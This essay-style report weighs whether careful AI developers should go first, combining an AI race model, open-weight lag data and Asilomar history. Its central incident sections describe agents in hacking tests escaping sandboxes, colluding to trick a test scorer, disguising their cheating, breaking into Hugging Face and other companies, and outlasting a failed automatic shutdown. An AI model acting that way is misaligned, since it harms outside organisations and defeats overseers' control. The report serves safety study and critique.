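Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. The risk depends only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams build nothing. If that level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

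A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The reasoning is simplest if no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Suppose there are *n* teams, all at safety level *s*, and one considers a tiny cut in safety. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and the team values winning instead of a rival at *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

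More teams therefore means less safety. So does more enmity. A high μ helps, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping. Putting μ = 2 and an enmity of 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

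Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when teams know each other's skill. The best team then always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second-best team allows. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know who is ahead have less reason to take risks.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. If each team knows only its own skill, the weak teams take the risks, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues think this matters only in very specific situations, and they generally advise encouraging teams to merge and to trust each other more.

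In the case with five teams who know nothing, if four choose a safety level of 0.4, a fifth that insists on complete safety has to be 0.6 more skilled than its best rival to win, on a scale that goes up to 2. It will usually lose, and its caution protects nobody if it does. Anthropic's reason for staying commercially strong is much the same. But a team that wants to win has to give up some of the safety that was its reason for entering, and in this model every team makes that calculation, including the well-meaning ones.

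A developer that tries to warn society early by publishing how fast it is progressing informs rivals as well as legislators. The model includes only rivals, so publishing can look harmful in it. The actual effect depends on which group makes better use of the information, and the model can't be used to determine that.

The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. The race has one round, only the first AI matters, and no team may stay out. All teams also have the same values, so the model can't represent a developer that cares more than others about avoiding disaster. Still, it shows why 2% is an optimistic figure for a careful developer that has to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same pressure on governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.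 It also mentions the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors decides for everyone.

### How quickly others catch up

The best numerical evidence for premise 1 is that open-weight models have stayed close behind the leading companies' models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of major open-weight releases from the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were also two to six months behind when they came out.

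Other measurements roughly agree. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. The gap seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests.

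A capability will therefore probably not stay with the company that first reaches it. The true gaps are probably a bit longer than Raschka's, because companies may reach a score privately before they release anything, but nobody claims that they last decades.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the leaders had never gone ahead. The followers knew that the capability was possible, and they could sometimes train their own models on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Without a leader, they might not have progressed as fast. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an argument that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. If so, a leader that stopped would slow its followers too, and the delay would be longer than three months.

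Whether the research would happen anyway also depends on who abstains. If one frontier company stops, others of similar strength can still lead. Anthropic in effect tried a small version of abstaining when it held back its first Claude in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race Anthropic had hoped not to encourage began without it. If all the frontier companies stopped together, open-weight developers would have nobody to follow, and we can't infer how fast they would move from a gap measured while they had leaders to follow.

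So a single company can make a good case that someone else will soon build what it declines to build. But the same figures don't support Clune's broader claim that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI.

### Scientists who held back

Plenty of people want to do that research. The organisers of a workshop on recursive self-improvement, planned for a major AI conference in April 2026, expected more than 500 participants. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the researchers behind the interview study with Field, called the situation "completely wild and crazy" and "unconscionable". He complained that people were treating self-improvement like an arcane maths problem, without taking its effects on society seriously.

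Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could emphasise safety more clearly and said work on it would be very welcome. But Zhuge thought self-improvement was still at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. This doesn't really answer Krueger's objection. If the danger lies in what the research leads to, it is easiest to stop early, before large companies and careers depend on continuing.

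Krueger's complaint doesn't refute premise 1 either. If 500 people want to do something, one of them can fairly say that the other 499 will do it anyway. His point is closer to Glover's about what colleagues come to accept. A workshop where safety is optional makes the research look ordinary, which brings in more people, and each of them can then say that the others would do it anyway.

In December 2024, by contrast, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves, but all known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably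 couldn't infect it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants with very little to stop it. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not so dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts to make one.

One of the 38 was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to continue the discussion. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict, because mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs and are far less dangerous than a living mirror cell.

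Mirror bacteria are a good counterexample to the idea that scientists always do whatever they can. Adamala and her colleagues used theory and existing knowledge to describe the hazard without building it, then asked everybody to stop. She didn't reason that she should make the first mirror bacterium responsibly because a less careful biologist would make one anyway.

But their restraint hasn't faced a hard test. The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to choose not to make one, and nobody had raised $650 million on the promise of one. Mirror life isn't yet evidence against Clune's view that humanity soon builds whatever it can, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium.

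It also helped that some of the people calling for a stop might otherwise have done the work. This was less true of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed when it launched. Seven months later, Clune's company, which has "superintelligence" in its name, announced itself publicly.

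That sequence is some evidence for premise 1, since a well-known appeal did not stop well-funded people from starting. But the signatories asked for a moratorium that would bind everyone, and no government had tried one, so the sequence doesn't show that prohibition fails.

### Pausing if the others pause

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said that slowing AI development to gain more time would probably be good, if it could be done effectively. It expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everybody could verify it. On this position, whether the research would happen anyway depends on what those other developers do.

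Anthropic's conditions for a pause are demanding. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. Countries have built systems to verify arms treaties, but Anthropic points out that these took decades.

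Anthropic says that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. It would change which laboratory leads without creating the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

If Anthropic is more careful than the company that would replace it at the front, its pause could make the next few months more dangerous. But a lone pause would also leave fewer companies in the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 50% when no team knows its own skill or any other team's. The model assumes that all teams are equally well-meaning, so it leaves out the loss of a more careful leader, which is what Anthropic is worried about. Followers would also have one fewer leader to copy, and governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up large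 revenues because it thought the research too dangerous. The effect on governments is uncertain, but it is what Glover meant about Bertrand Russell.

The case for a joint pause depends on what each developer wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this for states, mainly the United States and China, with the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

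Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. Racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, so they reduce the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race. They also doubt that the winner of a race would gain lasting dominance, partly because a rival might steal its model or sabotage its data centres, so they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. With these changes, a side that expects the other to hold back gains nothing by racing.

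This doesn't fully support their argument. In the revised version, racing is still never the worse choice, because holding back against a rival that races gives 0 and racing gives 1. A nervous government would race just in case. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that no rival is certain to race and that a country makes its rivals more likely to race by racing itself. Racing can convince rivals that they are in danger or that mutual restraint is hopeless. The two philosophers also said in July 2025 that a full race had not yet begun, citing the modest government investment in frontier AI and the number of open-weight models. They take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what.

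If Anthropic means what it says, it must prefer a joint pause to racing alone. Otherwise, it would have a reason to start again as soon as the others stopped. If all developers had that preference, a pause could hold once each was confident that the others were keeping to it. Trust and verification would still be difficult, but that would not make the research inevitable.

AI developers also differ most from George on this point, because his rival would want the weapons job even if George had never existed. But an AI company's rival may be doing the research because of other companies. Glover didn't think it helped to ask "what if everyone did that?", because a full description of George's choice includes the fact that an equally qualified person is waiting to take the job. Among AI developers, somebody else may be ready to do the research because everyone uses the excuse that somebody else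 will.

It is unclear how many developers are in this position. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China. He thinks a global pause is unachievable without China, doubts that China would join, and adds that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of AI chips. If even one well-equipped developer would continue the research regardless, premise 1 holds for the others, at least until they find a way to stop that developer.

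Anthropic's statement is a non-binding expectation, and the company gives up nothing under it until its rivals stop. It did say it would help build the systems needed to verify a pause. Outsiders can judge how serious it is by how much money and staff it puts into that work, and whether it says in advance what evidence from a rival would be enough for it to stop.

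## Whether careful developers avoid accidents

Even if somebody is sure to do the research, having a careful developer do it helps only if that developer causes less harm than others would. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Most of these break-ins happened during tests of what a model could do, which is supposed to be the easiest kind of risky AI research to do safely.

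### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find a security flaw in software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The models ran in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and were not supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) said it tested the models without some of the safeguards its products have because it wanted to know the most they could do. The model behind most of what followed was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

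OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the suspicious activity to agents but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it, and testing resumed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the people leading the repair did not realise that the agents were communicating with each other or understand why it mattered.

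Over the following days, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately helped one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident with colleagues from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They gained nothing by joining, and most already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

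Hugging Face stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models had carried it out. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff contained it and reported it to law enforcement. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about odd activity in their own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed OpenAI's role on 21 July.

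The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. Axios reports that they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents also got into a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal Labs, and into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

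OpenAI could have acted on the warnings, even though it couldn't have known about every flaw in the software it relied on. It already had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but it used them on much of its training and not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version of the monitors it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

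OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and locked away the prototype. It now requires the monitors whenever its stronger models train or take tests with access to tools. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule had been in place on 27 June and OpenAI had rated the alert as severe, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

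The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Another unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's safety policy, which required a pause at that level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

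### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, Claude was supposed to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside security firm, had provided the test environment. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

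Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic said the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

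In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and it stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It has asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what it may and may not touch, and to watch the test as it runs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously argued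 there was no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

Meta and Google were less forthcoming. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed a break-in on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague.

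Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and decided it did not have to tell the public. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal wrote about them. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

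| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September |
| Google | May | End of July | September |

None of these developers noticed a break-in at another organisation while it was happening. Anthropic looked because of OpenAI's disclosure, which came after Hugging Face had caught the intruder. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Amodei that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents (Casar (2026)). Judging by the dates alone, his criticism is fair.

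Irregular was also involved in the Meta and Google tests. The earlier example assumed that two projects' risks were independent, but here three competing companies used the same contractor, and all had trouble with test environments that were open to the internet. Each developer's own precautions helped much less if nobody checked the contractor's.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI announced its new safeguards on 18 August. On 20 September, an agent on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, though it wasn't supposed to have internet access. The queries did little harm in themselves. Monitors flagged them within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the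 gap and checked for others by having people attack the system.

Fifteen minutes is a big improvement on the spring, when the company took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. But a quick alarm is of limited use if the shutdown doesn't work. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

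In late July OpenAI had described a small number of older incidents besides the one at Hugging Face, none as severe. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, it had acknowledged dozens more by late September, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and some in which its agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education saw no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

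Outsiders were also finding things that OpenAI had not reported. Transluce, an independent AI research group, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this. The first counts at both OpenAI and Anthropic were too low, which is a reason to treat any developer's first count as a minimum.

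### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards and then tell it to hack something. A test with the safeguards on can be as misleading as gpt-oss's zero in biology, and ordinary users sometimes find ways around refusals. A developer also needs to know what the model can do without safeguards to decide how strong they should be.

But the bare model is also the version most dangerous to other people. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, as CyberScoop also reported. Testing it that way would have been much safer for Hugging Face, but it would have measured the product rather than the model.

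The dilemma is real, but it applies only to safeguards that change what the model does. Refusals and filters do this, so they lower its score. A sealed sandbox doesn't make the model refuse anything, and a monitor or a person with the authority to stop the test affects the result only by stepping in. OpenAI had to do without refusals to get its measurement, but it didn't need to give up monitoring. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, saying that removing safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

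Some precautions don't make tests less accurate. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during it were among those 198. Agents that couldn't find a legitimate solution looked for another kind. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, and to give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements about the test that may turn out to be false.

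Containment makes tests less realistic, though. A sealed practice network can't fully show what a model would do to a real organisation, and the model may recognise it as a test. In one test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Altogether, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, Axios reports. AISI is a government tester with no product to rush to market, so commercial pressure can't fully explain such accidents.

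Developers also cannot rely on monitors alone. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but another kind that reviews the record afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most.

### What the developers said and what outsiders found

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models appeared to believe it. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped on its own.

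By September Anthropic had revised most of this. Its researchers re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until that evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped attacking kept going in most re-runs, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

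Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the first explanation was more flattering, and it was the one available while the story was news. Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer models about 30%, but Anthropic isn't sure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

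OpenAI blames its models, its training and its own procedures. The models cheated to get higher scores, rarely gave up on impossible tasks and adopted goals from one another. During one training run, some had been rewarded after using unintended methods, which probably encouraged more of this behavior. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the research firm IANS, emphasizes the procedures. Security experts at IANS thought OpenAI's report left open what standards and governance the industry should adopt.

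The investigation by METR and Redwood was independent in useful ways. The investigators took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They found that agents had tried to disguise their cheating in the records but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, and nearly all the data came from a single week. Greenblatt lists what the agreement left out, including the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the planned remedies. Those topics matter most for judging whether OpenAI is a careful developer.

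Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). If they are right, prevention also requires models that behave properly when the controls fail. OpenAI and Anthropic say this too, but neither says it knows how to guarantee such behavior.

Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, was more sceptical of the developers, saying that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that the published tests may not represent how the companies had used the models (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic had told Casar that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented all three of the first incidents, but he complained that outsiders couldn't check this because the company had withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5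 transcript and agreed to an investigation by METR on broader terms than OpenAI gave, initially for eight weeks and with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Whether the harm bought a useful lesson

On one reading, these developers caused the kind of harm their tests were meant to help prevent, to people who had never agreed to take part. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and advised users to change theirs. They had to run their analysis on an open-weight model because the commercial models they tried first refused to help. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into couldn't protect themselves because they didn't know about the break-ins.

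On a more charitable reading, the damage was limited and the world learned something while the stakes were low. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and only simulated its destructive commands. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, both called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra added in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get.

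This view has considerable merit. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records within two days. Anthropic's disclosure is probably the best evidence in the episode for premise 2, because the known victims had noticed nothing and the company could have kept quiet with little risk. OpenAI deserves somewhat less credit, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and, as The Decoder notes, contacted the FBI. Google had much the same choice as Anthropic but kept quiet until the press found out.

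The argument from limited harm is weaker. Damage at Hugging Face stayed limited mainly because the agents' goal was to get the answers to a test and Hugging Face caught them. OpenAI's precautions did little to limit it. Agents with a more destructive goal would have had the same access.

Researchers also probably didn't need real victims to learn all this. In work published on 31 August, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. It then tested the model in scenarios where another AI model made up the result of every action, so that nothing real could happen. The model showed a tendency to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outsiders. This is the kind of harmful-model research that works well, and researchers learned much the same lesson from it without touching anyone's servers. But Anthropic used OpenAI's published details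 to design the scenarios, so the accident did help researchers see what to look for.

### The missing comparison

None of this refutes premise 2, because careless developers might have had more accidents. To find out, one would need to know how often their models break into other people's systems per test, with models of similar ability and an equally thorough search of the records.

In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate can't be compared with that of less careful developers, because none of them has published one.

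A careless developer is less likely to search its records and less likely to publish what it finds. If it reports no incidents, there may have been none, it may not have looked, or it may have found some and not disclosed them. Simply counting disclosed incidents therefore makes the developers that search hardest look worst.

Victims may not be able to identify the developer whose model attacked them. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and still couldn't tell whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If a less candid company's model broke into a system, the victim might mistake it for an ordinary criminal or not notice the break-in at all.

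The less careful developers may also have lacked models strong enough to cause this kind of accident. If the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, the gap AISI found, they should reach the level of OpenAI's July models between about November 2026 and February 2027. A lack of such accidents before then would not be evidence that these developers are more careful, because their models would be weaker.

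Experiments within a single company offer a partial substitute. The model that Anthropic trained in the flawed environments behaved much worse in the simulations than the company's ordinary models did. This result and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggest that precautions work when developers use them. The experiments can't show whether a developer racing at the frontier will keep using them. Anthropic says that by the spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, but some flawed ones still got through.

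That resembles the behaviour of the teams in the race model, and it matters for the earlier example with invented numbers, where the case for going first depended heavily on the careful project's own risk. The incidents of 2026 were not disasters on that scale, and we can't use them to work out the real percentages. But Anthropic's testing before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe, and OpenAI had warnings that it didn't understand, so a developer's own estimate of its risk is probably too low.

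## What biology shows about early rules

A developer that goes first and has some accidents may still be worth having if its results reach rule-makers in time. That is premise 3. The best-known reason to doubt it is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily control a new technology, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and jobs depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

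Doing the risky research first is an attempt to learn about the technology while it is still easy to steer. The attempt fails if the knowledge still comes too late, or if the research also speeds up the technology's development. Biologists have publicly faced this problem twice, and people on both sides of the AI argument cite what happened.

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described her next project at a summer course. She wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught on the course, feared that the result might give people cancer, as he and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022). He contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, according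 to the historian Doogab Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), but Mertz gave up the experiment.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms, became much easier in 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy the joined DNA. By October they and another of Berg's students had done it with DNA from a frog. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a type of drug resistance that their species didn't already have. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria.

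So the pause came after the first gene splicing, but before the experiments that most worried the signatories. They didn't know whether those experiments were dangerous, and they didn't propose that the most careful laboratory try one and report the results.

### Rules that started strict

In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched its estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

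| Level | Kind of experiment | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards are well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | New combinations that are unlikely to make an organism more harmful | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate risk | A real chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
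| High risk | Possible harm is severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

Some experiments were too dangerous even for the top level. Scientists were to put off cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

The weakened hosts were probably the cleverest idea at the meeting. Air filters and gloves work only if people use them properly, but a bacterium that can't survive outside the laboratory greatly reduces the danger even when somebody makes a mistake. Participants held unscheduled workshops to design such bacteria and agreed to share improved versions freely. Berg and colleagues expected these organisms to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", but insisted that laboratories test them rigorously first.

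The statement also contains a partial answer to Collingridge. Berg and colleagues admitted that their risk estimates were largely intuitive, so they recommended stricter precautions at the start and regular revision as knowledge improved. Rule-makers who do this can act before they understand a technology. If they overestimate the danger, they lose some time and convenience but can loosen the rules later.

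### Who was in the room

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who did or planned to do the research, people the session chairs had picked, and experts on its hazards. A few lawyers also attended. One participant recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that four non-scientists had the job of telling the scientists how severely society would punish them if something escaped.

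David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist. When they asked him about the hazards of mixing DNA from bacteria and higher organisms, he proposed discussing eugenics and who controls the direction of research, and they didn't invite him.

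The Asilomar conference left out military uses, which looks worse in hindsight. The Soviet Union sent three respected scientists who hid their links to its biological weapons programme, which was planning to use recombinant DNA, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The conference's rules were meant to prevent accidents and did nothing to stop a government from developing weapons.

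Most participants also didn't know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Berg knew, and he worried that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety.

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* summarises critics' view that scientists set the ethical questions aside to persuade the public that scientists should stay in control. The critics are largely right about who took part and what they discussed. In 2017, Baltimore called the meeting a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists, but he had helped to run it. Still, the narrow agenda is probably one reason the participants could agree on so much in under four days. A meeting that also tried to settle eugenics and germ warfare might have produced no rules at all.

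### The guidelines and their loosening

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of the research, issued guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter. At a public hearing beforehand, one leading scientist warned that people who did these experiments had a stake in what the rules allowed. Other critics complained that privately funded laboratories wouldn't have to obey. NIH largely followed the scientific experts' recommendations.

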